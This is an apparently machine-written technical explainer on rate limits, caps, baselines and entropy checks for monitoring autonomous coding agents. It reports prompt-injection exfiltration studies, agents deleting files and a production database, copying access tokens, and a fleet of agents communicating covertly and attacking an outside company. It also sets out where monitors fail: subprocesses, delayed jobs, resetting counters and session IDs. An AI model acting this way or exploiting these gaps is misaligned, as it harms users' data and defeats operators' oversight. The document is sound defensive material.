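# Rate Limits, Anomaly Detection and Entropy Checks for Autonomous Coding Agents

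## What does a coding agent do, and what can a monitor see?

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and call other software to complete a programming task. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands are examples. A developer types a request in ordinary English, and the agent works through it, sometimes for hours. It often runs with the developer's permissions on the machine and with nobody watching each step.

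Operators have a few fairly simple tools to limit or notice harm in such a run. A cap is a fixed limit on how many times an agent may take some action, such as deleting a file, in one session (one continuous run on a task). A rate limit restricts how often the agent may take that action per unit of time. A baseline is a statistical description of the agent's normal behaviour, built from past sessions, that a monitor compares with the current session. An entropy check measures how unpredictable the characters in the agent's output are, since encoded data tends to look more random than code or prose. How well these tools work depends on what agents do and which of their actions leave a record.

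### From request to finished change

The model only takes in text and returns text. The harness, the program around the model, does everything else. It carries out the model's requests and enforces permissions and limits. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, writes this arrangement as a loop of about ten lines.

Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a failing test in a date-parsing library. The harness starts a history with this request and sends it to the model with a list of available tools. The model's response contains a tool call, which is a request for the harness to act, in this case by running the test suite. The harness runs it, adds the response and the error message to the history, and sends the longer history back. The model's next responses contain calls to read a source file, edit it, and run the tests again, and the harness handles each in the same way. When a response contains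 no tool call, the harness treats it as the final reply and shows it to the developer, who reads that the bug is gone and all tests pass.

Permissions apply when the harness acts. Many harnesses have a planning mode, where the agent may look but not change anything, and a working mode, where it may edit files and run builds. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) says that, for each tool, a user can allow every use, approve uses one at a time, or forbid the tool. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that developers who approve uses one at a time get used to the prompts and approve risky actions without reading them.

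The history mixes trusted and untrusted text, and the model reads all of it as one text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) counts the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted. It counts file contents, command output and any configuration file that a project contributor can edit as untrusted.

### Three kinds of trouble

**Runaway loops and mistaken bulk changes.** Without anyone being hostile, an agent working on its assigned task may fail to stop, or may repeat one error many thousands of times. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. Their analyser reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In one case, the program keeps calling the model as long as the model's output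 contains a request for another web search, and the code doesn't count the rounds. The common agent frameworks offer limits on turns or iterations, but developers leave them out or place them where they don't cover the loop that needs them.

A bulk mistake can be over much sooner. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes the deletion as alleged. According to Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026), the agent was clearing out a test copy of the project, as its task required, but 614 folders in the copy were links to the live files, and the deletion followed the links.

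**Prompt injection** hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given them. NVIDIA's security team calls this the primary threat to coding agents and says the instructions can arrive through a malicious repository or pull request, a project's version history, the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session, or the responses of outside tools. The usual fear is exfiltration, the movement of data to someone not entitled to it, since developers' machines tend to hold passwords and access keys.

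Sometimes an agent overreaches, exceeding its instructions with no attacker involved. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) distinguishes this from scheming because the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, but by steps that a reasonable user would not expect. The paper cites OpenAI's disclosure that its model GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had asked it only to keep the job alive.

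Estimates of how often coding agents overreach depend heavily on the study and its method. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 harmless tasks that tempted the agent to overstep, such as a request to tidy a folder that also holds the only backup of some production passwords. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask more often. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents deliberately vague instructions for operating live systems and found that they crossed at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Both studies chose tasks to provoke overreach. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and attributed 10.20% of the episodes of misalignment between developer and agent (not of all sessions) to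 overreach. Lim and Neo had a second model steer real sessions into awkward situations, and gave about seven in ten of the results the lowest possible score for overeagerness.

Rate limits, anomaly detection and entropy checks match these problems only roughly. Rate limits suit loops and bulk changes, because the harm grows with the number of actions. Anomaly detection mainly defends against hijacking, because an agent that follows a stranger's instructions will probably open files or contact addresses that its task gives it no reason to touch. Entropy checks look only for encoded data being sent out, which would normally happen after a hijack.

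None of these checks is designed specifically to catch overreach, where an agent does something nobody requested. Comparing the agent's actions with a baseline of normal behaviour comes closest, and may catch the cruder cases. Gui gave nine models hard repair tasks in a sealed environment and found that nearly all of them looked for the finished answer. Some searched the entire disk, which is unusual for a bug fix. But an unrequested action can also be a single action of an ordinary kind. At PocketOS, a small software company, an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the production database and its backups. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* retells the founder's account, in which the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the hosting provider, so no sensible cap on calls would have stopped it.

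### Where a monitor can look

An operator can collect evidence at six points, and each has its own blind spot.

| Observation point | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply | The model's account of its own work | Any action the account leaves out |
| Tool-call arguments and results | Each request to the harness, in order, and the output that came back | What a command does once it is running |
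| Operating-system events | Programs started, files opened and connections made, including those of scripts | The reason for any of it |
| Network traffic | Destinations, times and sizes; contents only where the monitor can get at them unencrypted | Whatever stays on the machine |
| File differences | Files that appeared, changed or vanished between two snapshots | Files merely read; changes undone before the second snapshot |
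| The model's internal states | Numerical activity that may indicate what the model is processing | Effects outside the model |

The log of tool calls is often the natural place to count actions for caps, but it can miss much of what an agent does through the shell, the tool it uses to run commands. One shell call can contain a whole program, or start one already on the disk, and that program can loop over ten thousand files and open its own network connections. The log will hold only one call, the text of the command, and whatever the program printed. According to NVIDIA's guidance, once control passes to a subprocess, the application that launched it can neither see nor control what happens next. Infobae reports that the file deletion of September 2026 removed about 55,550 files, including test copies, in 103 seconds. That is about 540 a second, far too fast for a model to have requested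 each deletion separately. Some agents use little besides the shell, so their call logs may show little of what they do.

A monitor that watches only the shell misses what the harness does with its own built-in tools, which never pass through a shell. Qu and colleagues first tried intercepting commands such as those for deleting files or contacting a server, but this missed every read and edit made with the built-in tools. They ended up combining the intercepted commands with the agent's official event stream and with snapshots of the files before and after each run.

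Operating-system events show what an agent's scripts do, but not their purpose. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) observe in *AgentSight* that a monitor at this level cannot distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. Rules written to catch intruders can also flag harmless agents. Their tool records system events together with the agent's exchanges with its model, which it captures before encryption, and links the two by process ancestry, timing and matching file names or addresses. In one test, a project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. The tool reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model that read the result recognised the attack. The monitoring slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

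Timing and process ancestry can't connect harm to an agent when the harm comes later. For example, an agent can schedule a job that the operating system starts an hour after the session ends. The call log shows the agent setting up the job but not what the job later did, and a monitor that follows only the agent's own processes misses the later run. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels every file the agent writes. Any program that later opens the file inherits the label, so an analyst can trace the program back to the original exchange with the model. The slowdown was at most 8% across three tasks. The only evidence that the tracing works is two case studies, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often a label spreads too far or gets lost.

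Coding agents complicate network monitoring because the files they read usually leave the machine as part of normal work. The harness sends the history, including the contents of those files, to the model on every turn, and the model usually runs on someone else's servers. A monitor of egress, which is any traffic leaving the agent's environment, has to separate out this stream before it can assess the rest.

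### Why the reply is not enough: "Silent Egress"

The final reply is the easiest thing to check and the only thing many users read. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it reveals about what the agent did. The study used a web assistant that ran on the same kind of loop as a coding agent. It used a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, and had a piece of secret data in its context. The user always asked it to summarise a web page. The software automatically fetched the page and pasted its text into the context, including a hidden instruction to send the secret to a certain address. The researchers ran a server at that address and recorded every request it received. They counted a run as a leak if a request arrived, regardless of what the agent had told the user.

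The experiment varied where the instruction appeared (title, page description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. Each of the 16 combinations had 30 runs, and 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%) produced a request to the server. The per-condition figures add up to 238 of 240 runs when the agent was to send the secret whole and 185 of 240 when it was to send it in pieces.

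In 95% of the successful attacks, the user asked for a summary and got a harmless one. The leak happened in a tool call midway through the loop, and a model doesn't have to mention its tool calls in its final reply. Checking only the replies would therefore have caught at most about one leak in twenty, however good the checker was.

Lan and colleagues say their setup favours the attacker, so the 88% should not be read as a forecast. The secret was in plain view in the context, the system prompt contained little beyond the format for tool calls, and they tried only one model. The share of harmless replies probably applies more widely, since it follows from how agents are built, but it also rests on one model and one kind of request.

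Lan and colleagues ran 120 controls with ordinary pages, and the collection server received nothing. They take this to show that egress is an unusually clean signal, but it was clean in the laboratory because they knew which address belonged to the attacker. An operator watching a real agent download packages and push code does not know which addresses belong to attackers.

They also tested each defence in 30 runs, in a condition where every undefended run leaked. A warning in the system prompt to ignore instructions from web content reduced the leak rate to 66.7%, and labelling the web text as untrusted had no effect. A list of permitted domains, enforced outside the model, blocked every attempt. There were also no leaks with an entropy filter on outgoing requests, but the agent made no attempts in those runs, so the result is not evidence that entropy checks work. Lan and colleagues suggest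 that the model avoids random-looking output when it is being monitored. This is hard to believe, because the filter acts only on finished requests and so gives the model nothing to react to before its first attempt.

### How to score a detector

Claims about monitors come in a handful of standard measures. Take 1,000 invented sessions, of which 100 are attacks:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
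| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall and the false positive rate each use only one row of the table, so they don't depend on the mix of sessions. Precision uses both rows, so it falls as attacks become rarer.

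When Qu and colleagues compared their automatic judge of overreach with human labels on 50 runs, recall was 1.00 and precision was 0.76. The judge caught everything the humans had flagged, but about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

All of these figures assume a fixed alarm threshold, but most detectors produce a score and the operator picks the threshold. AUROC, also written AUC, describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless case, with ties counting half. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless sessions score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, two detectors with the same AUROC can differ a good deal at very low false positive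 rates, which is where an operator with thousands of sessions a day would have to set the alarm.

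## How do per-session caps work, and what do they stop?

The simplest score a monitor can give a session is a count, and a cap is a threshold on that count. Unlike most detectors, a cap can also prevent the harm it detects. The harness, or another program that the agent's requests must pass through, adds one to the count before carrying out each request, and refuses any request that would exceed the limit. The operator doesn't need to know what an attack looks like, but must decide what to count, over what period, and across how many agents.

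### Counters, windows and buckets

A per-session cap uses a counter that starts at zero when the session begins and only goes up. Under a cap of 200 file writes, the 201st fails, whether the agent attempts it after four minutes or nine hours.

A rate limit has to track time. The simplest kind counts the actions in each calendar minute and resets to zero when the next minute begins. With a limit of 30 writes a minute, an agent could write 30 files in the last second of one minute and 30 more in the first second of the next. A sliding window prevents this. The limiter records the time of every recent write and, for each new request, counts the writes in the past 60 seconds, so that no 60-second stretch contains more than 30.

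But coding agents don't work at a steady pace. grith's *Rate limiting*, the documentation of a proxy that screens agents' operations, gives the example of a session that writes 50 files in 30 seconds while reorganising code, then sits idle for ten minutes. The session averages fewer than five files a minute, but a strict limit of 30 a minute would stop it at the 31st file.

A token bucket allows for such bursts. Imagine a bucket that holds up to b permits and starts full. (The traditional name for the permits is tokens, but they have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model reads and writes.) Each action uses up one permit, and when the bucket is empty the next action has to wait or fail. New permits arrive at a rate of r per minute, and any that arrive when the bucket is full are lost. In t minutes an agent can use at most the b permits that were there at the start plus the rt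 that have arrived since:

actions in time t ≤ b + rt

A bucket that holds 90 file-write permits and refills at 30 a minute lets the burst of 50 files through without delay, but over an hour it allows 90 + 30 × 60 = 1,890 writes. If the operator adds a session cap of 200, the agent can make 90 writes at once and the other 110 as permits arrive, which takes 110/30 minutes, or 3 minutes and 40 seconds.

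A rate limit slows fast damage so that somebody has time to notice it, but it does little about slow waste, which a total can stop. In the bulk deletion of September 2026, about 55,550 files were reportedly deleted in 103 seconds. A bucket of the same size on deletions would have allowed at most 141 in that time, provided that it counted individual deletions and not commands. A loop that calls a model every ten seconds makes only six calls a minute, which few rate limits would forbid, but 8,640 calls a day. A limit on total calls would stop that loop. A limit of 200 deletions in total would also have stopped the bulk deletion on its own, in less than half a second.

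### What to count

The choice of unit matters at least as much as the number.

| Unit | What a cap on it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Loops | The cost of a call, which can vary enormously |
| Tool calls, by type | Repeated requests of one kind | One command that does the work of thousands |
| Files changed | The breadth of a change | A complete rewrite of one important file |
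| Lines changed | The size of a change | One wrong line in a critical place |
| Deletions | Loss of files | Files that survive with ruined contents |
| Bytes sent | The volume of data that leaves | A short secret, such as a password |
| Money | The bill | Harmful actions that cost almost nothing |

Model calls are easy to count but a poor guide to cost, because the harness resends the whole history on every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the nth call has 2,000n input tokens, and n calls together have 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2. That is 650,000 tokens for 25 calls and 10.1 million for 100, so four times as many calls mean more than fifteen times as much input. Discounts for repeated text reduce this growth but don't eliminate it. Microsoft, describing its cost-control system TokenOps, adds that the same task may take three rounds or thirty, and that a single step with a lot of reasoning can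 use thousands of tokens. A step limit has to allow for the thirty rounds, so it hardly limits spending.

Tool-call counts don't measure how much an agent changes through the shell. If an agent renames a function across a codebase with a single search-and-replace command, 4,000 files may change while the session's count rises by one shell command and no edit calls.

A cap on the number of files changed applies equally whether the agent changed them through 4,000 edit calls or one command. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents as automated jobs on a repository, gives the agent read-only permissions. The agent records its changes as a patch, and a separate job applies the patch and opens a pull request. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, a patch may touch at most 100 different files by default. If it touches more, the job doesn't create the pull request and reports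 the exact number of files.

File differences can be counted only after the work is finished. This is acceptable when the agent works on a disposable copy, but it can't stop the agent from deleting live files. For live files, the operator needs a counter on operating-system events, which registers each write or deletion as it happens and can stop a command partway. But installing a package or building a project can write thousands of files, so the counter has to exclude the folders for dependencies and build output, and it then misses whatever the agent does there. Stopping a command partway can also leave a project half changed, which may be harder to repair than a finished mistake.

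Deletions are probably the best candidate for a tight cap. Most coding tasks need few of them outside build folders, and they are among the hardest actions to undo. A cap on exfiltration would naturally count bytes sent, but even a low cap would let a password through.

### What current products limit

Most built-in limits on coding agents count money or the tokens that cost money. GitHub Copilot's session limits, now in public preview, count AI credits, GitHub's billing unit. According to GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK*, the count includes the main agent's model calls, the work of subagents (agents it starts for parts of the task) and compaction (summarising a history that has grown too long). The limit is a soft cap because the cost of a response is known only when the response comes back. Copilot therefore lets a response in progress finish and then blocks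 the next model call, according to GitHub's developer documentation.

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that an organisation uses to route its agents' model calls. The example in LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* allows a session 25 calls and $5, after which the gateway returns an error for every further call. The gateway adds each call's cost to a running total after the call and checks that total before the next one, so a session can overshoot its budget, as it can with Copilot. In the sample error message, the session has spent $5.0032 against a budget of $5.00. That excess is trivial, but an agent with several calls in progress at once could exceed the budget by the cost of all of them. TokenOps prevents this by calculating the most that each call could cost before making it. If that amount would not fit into the remaining budget, TokenOps shortens the permitted answer or refuses the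 call, so some runs will stop with money left.

Claude Code can cap turns and estimated spending. According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, both caps work only in print mode, the non-interactive mode meant for scripts, and turns are unlimited unless the operator sets a cap. Anthropic warns that spending can exceed the cap and that the estimate can differ from the bill.

Codex has a token budget for each rollout, which is one run with all its agent threads. The code change that defined the setting, by rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*, also provides for reminders to the model, by default after each tenth of the budget. Operators can weight the tokens the model reads differently from those it writes, and the example in the code change counts a token read as a tenth of a token written. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, describes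 the limit as a soft boundary, where threads finish their current response before the harness aborts their later turns.

These budgets would not stop a mass deletion, which uses very few tokens. An operator who wants to count file operations in Codex can write a hook, a command that the harness runs at set points such as before or after a tool call. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists these points. Such a hook still counts tool calls, so it would also miss multiple file operations made by a single shell command.

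GitHub Agentic Workflows comes closer to counting consequences. Besides limiting patch size, it sets a separate maximum for each type of write operation. The defaults are very low, with an agent able to create one issue and close one issue per run, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* also lists a default time limit of 20 minutes for the agent's step.

In its published defaults, grith limits each session to 30 file writes, 20 shell commands and 60 network requests a minute. Calls above a limit, up to three times it, go into a queue for a human reviewer, who can approve the rest of the burst in one decision. Beyond that, or if the burst lasts longer than 30 seconds, the proxy refuses the calls. The bucket of 90 in the earlier example uses these numbers, but grith's rule is stricter because the burst of 50 files would need approval. A session that makes 29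 file writes a minute can make 1,740 an hour without entering the queue. According to the documentation, the filter misses slow attacks that stay below the caps and leaves those to behavioural monitoring.

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* gives no fixed numbers, but recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day, along with a cap on tool calls per session. The program that enforces these limits should run outside the agent's loop, so that a manipulated prompt can't override them, and should check the budget before each call, because an alert after the money is spent comes too late. The same approach seems right for safety limits. If the system prompt merely asks the model to delete no more than ten files, an agent following an attacker's instructions can ignore the limit.

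### Choosing the number

Operators usually choose a cap by looking at past harmless sessions. Suppose an operator counts the files changed in each of 1,000 such sessions. The median is 6, and 99% of the sessions changed 120 or fewer. A cap of 120 would interrupt about one harmless session in a hundred. A team that runs 50 sessions a day would see an interruption about every other day, which is probably tolerable.

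Several caps together interrupt more sessions than any one of them does alone. If an operator caps seven units, each at a level that 99% of harmless sessions stay within, and the units vary independently, then 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%, of harmless sessions hit at least one cap. The units tend to rise together, because a bigger task uses more of each, so the true figure would be between 1% and 6.8%.

With few past sessions, the simplest cap is the largest count seen so far. If the next session is of the same kind as the n before it, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have the largest count, so the chance that the new one sets a record is at most 1/(n + 1). That is 10% after 9 sessions and 1% after 99. The same-kind condition is hard to meet, since a team that moves from fixing bugs to migrating a framework will break its old records at once. The limits grith suggests reflect this, ranging from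 30–60 file writes a minute for a small project to 100–200 for a very large shared repository. The logs also have to be clean, because a single undetected loop among the past sessions can raise the maximum so high that the cap is useless.

Past sessions show how low a cap can be before it disrupts normal work, but the highest acceptable cap depends on how much loss the operator can accept. If busy sessions sometimes need 120 deletions in a folder without a backup, and the operator could accept losing only 20 files from it, no cap can satisfy both limits. The operator then needs to back up the folder or have a person approve each deletion.

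GitHub advises starting with conservative limits and raising them as needed. It later raised its own default limit on patch size from 1,024 KB to 4,096 KB because workflows that produced 1.1 MB patches had been failing unexpectedly (GitHub, 2026). The limit had blocked legitimate work, mostly large generated files, and users had not known it existed.

### When the agent reaches the limit

The harness can stop the session, ask someone, or slow the agent down.

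Stopping is the only one of these that works when nobody is there. A scripted Copilot run ends when it reaches its limit, but that can happen in the middle of a task. An agent stopped after converting 200 of 340 files to a new format leaves a project in which neither the old code nor the new code works. This matters less if the agent was working on a copy, or if the harness saves the state and pauses. Vaughan (2026), in *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*, reports that Codex does the latter when a long-running goal exhausts its budget.

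In interactive work, it makes sense to ask the user whether to continue when a session reaches its cap. Copilot prompts the user to raise the limit, then continues from where it stopped. But a user who sees this prompt several times a day will soon raise the limit without looking, just as developers approve risky commands out of habit. Showing the count and the current task in the prompt ("412 files changed, task: fix a typo") at least gives the user a chance to notice a problem.

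Slowing a session gives the operator time to review it without stopping its work. AWS recommends slowing for sustained high usage across many sessions, and cutoffs for single runaway sessions. A slowed session still reaches the same total usage eventually, so slowing helps little unless someone reviews the session in the meantime.

When a run has spent about 80% of its budget, Microsoft's TokenOps switches to a cheaper model, shortens the prompt, or adds an instruction to answer from the material already collected. It halts the run only at the cap, because halting a legitimate run causes the outage the operator wanted to avoid. Microsoft compared this with no control in 27 scored trials. The mean cost per run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The trials were few, and finishing within the cap is close to what the system enforces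 by design. The figures also don't measure the quality of the cheaper answers, and Microsoft acknowledges that a cost cap can't assess it.

Caps mostly interfere with long legitimate tasks. Codex supports such tasks with goals, which OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes as persistent objectives for work where each step depends on what the last one revealed, such as tracking down a test that fails only occasionally. According to Willison's *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026), the agent keeps looping until it judges the goal complete or the token budget runs out. A 12-hour run can consume over 70% of a week's quota on OpenAI's Pro plan, according to Vaughan. A 20-minute time limit would end such a run before it was 3% complete. By most counts, a run like this looks the same as a runaway loop, except that it is making progress. TokenOps tries to detect a lack of progress with a rule that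 steps in when the same action keeps producing the same result. The rule would catch an agent that requests the same web page forever, but it would miss one that fails in a slightly different way each time.

### Subagents, restarts and fleets

A session cap limits work only if the work stays within the session. Microsoft found this out with an early version of TokenOps, in which a research agent passed its findings to a second agent that summarised them. The run had a cap of $2, but the agents ran as separate processes, each with its own counter in memory. Each counter started at zero and allowed $2, so the run could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft fixed this by having both agents read and write a single shared ledger.

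Copilot, Claude Code and Codex all count subagents' spending towards the main session's budget. Once spending reaches the cap, Claude Code also refuses to start new subagents and stops those running in the background. Codex also limits the number of agents, to six threads at a time by default, and doesn't let subagents start their own.

Without such a limit, the number of agents grows very fast. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. The fifth generation would have 3⁵ = 243 agents, bringing the total to 364. Agentic Workflows therefore lets a run assign work to only one further agent by default, which makes the growth linear. The chain could still go on indefinitely, so GitHub has other safeguards. For example, issues and comments that a workflow creates don't trigger further workflows.

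It is easy to overlook that an agent can exceed a per-session cap if the count restarts. When a user resumes a conversation in Claude Code, spending from earlier runs doesn't count towards the new cap, so a script that resumes a failed run up to ten times could spend more than $50 under a $5 cap. LiteLLM's counters expire after an hour by default. If the hour runs from the first call, a cap of 25 calls per session becomes 25 per hour, and an agent left running for eight hours could make 200. LiteLLM also relies on the caller to send a session ID with each call. Operators can set it to reject calls without one, but a program that sends a new ID each time would presumably get a new budget each time.

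Limiting usage across sessions requires a second cap, counted per task, user or day. GitHub Agentic Workflows can limit how many runs a user starts within a period, such as five an hour. By default, this limit exempts everyone with write access to the repository, so it doesn't stop a team member's stuck script from repeatedly starting new runs.

When many agents run at once, the operator can also add up their counts. An incident in July 2026 shows why this may be worth doing. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, and each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated what followed for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 of the agents found one another through a shared package store, used it as a message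 board, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly five days. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The mean was about 58 messages per agent. A cap of 200 messages per session would have seemed strict enough for a run of several days, yet an average agent would never have come near it. The fleet total was a much better signal. The agents were meant to be isolated, so the expected number of messages between them was zero. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand, or about 20 each. A fleet-wide alarm set at 1,000 messages would have gone off by then. This is hindsight, because the channel wasn't supposed to exist and nobody was counting messages on it.

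The mean also doesn't show how unevenly messages were distributed among agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that a single coordinating agent sent about 10% of all work assignments during its active periods. If, for illustration, a tenth of the agents had sent nine tenths of the messages, those 120 agents would have averaged 525 each, and the other 1,080 between six and seven. A cap of 200 would then have stopped a typical coordinator but almost none of the other agents.

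The effect of a cap also depends on what it counts. The raw record of the message board contained about 1.2 million entries, or around 1,000 per agent. The same cap of 200 would have stopped the average agent early if it counted entries, but that agent would have stayed far below the cap if it counted messages.

The budgets of individual agents also did not limit the project as a whole. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the board handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources as its own computing budget ran down. Each agent could have stayed within its limit while the work continued.

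Most actions have an expected total above zero, but a fleet count can still show small changes that no single session would. Suppose agents make 40 package requests each on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 30. If one agent makes ten more than usual, nobody could tell. For 1,200 agents that act independently, the expected total is 48,000, with a standard deviation of 30 × √1,200, or about 1,040. Ten extra requests from each agent add 12,000, more than eleven standard deviations. The calculation assumes the agents are independent, but agents in one fleet often aren't. If the package server fails for a few minutes and all 1,200 agents retry, the total jumps by just as much, even though the agents are behaving normally.

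## How is normal behaviour modelled, and how is a departure from it measured?

A cap works only for actions that the operator thought to count, whereas a monitor with a baseline flags any session that differs too much from past ones. The drawback is that an unusual session may not be harmful.

### From system calls to tool calls

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) assumes that someone who breaks into a computer will use it differently from its regular users. The model it describes keeps a statistical profile of each user's activity and compares new activity with that profile.

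Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of people. They recorded system calls, a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. To build a profile, they noted which calls came one, two and three places after each call in a normal run. They then paired the calls in a new run the same way and counted the pairs missing from the profile. In their example, a run of eight calls contains 18 pairs. Replacing one call creates four pairs that are not in the profile, a mismatch of 4/18, or 22%.

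For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but a profile of only about 1,500 different entries. That profile clearly distinguished sendmail from other common programs. But sendmail runs the same code every time, and Forrest and colleagues chose programs of this kind partly because their range of behaviour is limited. A coding agent decides what to do anew on each task, so its ordinary sessions vary far more.

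### Choosing features and collecting clean sessions

A monitor can't compare whole sessions directly, so the operator first picks some features to measure.

| Feature | What the monitor records | A harmless reason for change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool mix | Shares of reads, edits, shell commands and network calls | A different kind of task |
| Order of calls | Which call follows which | An updated model with new habits |
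| Paths touched | Folders read or written, and which are new | A new module in the project |
| Destinations | Domains contacted | A new dependency |
| Volume | Calls, files or bytes per session | A bigger task |
| Time | Gaps between calls, length of session | A slow build |

The categories of tool calls have to be fine enough to separate actions that matter for detection. In the GitHub agent sessions that *AgentLogs* (2026) collected, 37.4% of tool calls were shell commands, and a baseline that lumps them together can't distinguish running a test from uploading a file. *SWE-chat* (2026) used finer categories for nearly two million tool calls from real users' sessions, and found that shell commands for network use, such as curl and ssh, made up 1.6%. A rise in that share probably deserves more attention than a much larger change in the number of file reads.

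Normal behaviour also depends on the position in the session. Agents in *SWE-chat* mostly searched and read at the start of a request, then edited and built. The call that ends planning mode accounted for 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of last calls, so a call that is rare overall can be routine at a particular point.

A feature is also less useful if an attacker can control it. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that one of their detectors relied heavily on the average length of tool outputs, which include the attacker's text. When they artificially changed that length in the attack sessions, the recall of a detector that used it fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. Features that depend on the agent's actions are harder to manipulate, since the attacker needs some of those actions to happen.

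The next step is to collect clean sessions. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, did this both by running a program through as many normal uses as they could and by recording it in live use. An operator of coding agents can use either method. Live sessions reflect the real work but may contain an undetected attack. Sessions on test tasks in a sealed environment are much easier to keep clean, but they cover only the work that somebody thought to include.

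### Scoring one feature, or several together

The simplest score for a single feature is the z-score, the distance from the average in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A session's z-score is (x − μ) / σ, where x is the session's value, μ is the average over past sessions and σ is their standard deviation. If sessions contact 6 domains on average with a standard deviation of 2, a session that contacts 12 has a z-score of 3. If the values follow a bell curve, about one ordinary session in 740 would score 3 or higher.

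Agent data often don't follow a bell curve. In the sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analysed, 70% of Claude's tool calls took less than a second and together accounted for under 1% of total tool time, while the 4.9% that ran for more than a minute accounted for 92%. A few slow builds then determine both the mean and the standard deviation, so the z-score is not very informative for an ordinary call. Taking logarithms first, or using percentiles, makes the score more meaningful.

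Separate z-scores also miss odd combinations. The Mahalanobis distance, D, allows for features that normally rise and fall together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

In this formula, x and μ are lists of values, one for each feature, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how closely it moves with the others. Suppose the numbers of files read and files edited have a correlation of 0.8, because bigger tasks need more of both. A session two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. A session two standard deviations above average on reads and two below on edits has a distance of 6.3, although its z-scores are the same size. An agent that reads a lot and changes little may be gathering data to send out, or the user may have asked it a question about the code.

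With 20 features, the matrix has 210 separate entries to estimate, so a few dozen clean sessions would not be enough.

### Comparing a tool mix with the baseline

For shares that add up to 100%, a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the baseline share of tool i is pᵢ and the session's share is qᵢ, then

D(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ)

It is zero when the two mixes are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls in a session:

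| Type of call | Baseline share | Calls in session | Session share | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 50% | 8 | 40% | −0.129 |
| Edit | 20% | 2 | 10% | −0.100 |
| Shell | 25% | 5 | 25% | 0 |
| Network | 5% | 5 | 25% | 0.580 |
| Total | 100% | 20 | 100% | 0.352 |

The divergence is about 0.35 bits, and the network calls account for all of the excess. To judge whether chance could explain it, the operator can convert it to the G statistic, where n is the number of calls:

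G = 2n × ln 2 × D = 2 × 20 × 0.693 × 0.352 ≈ 9.8

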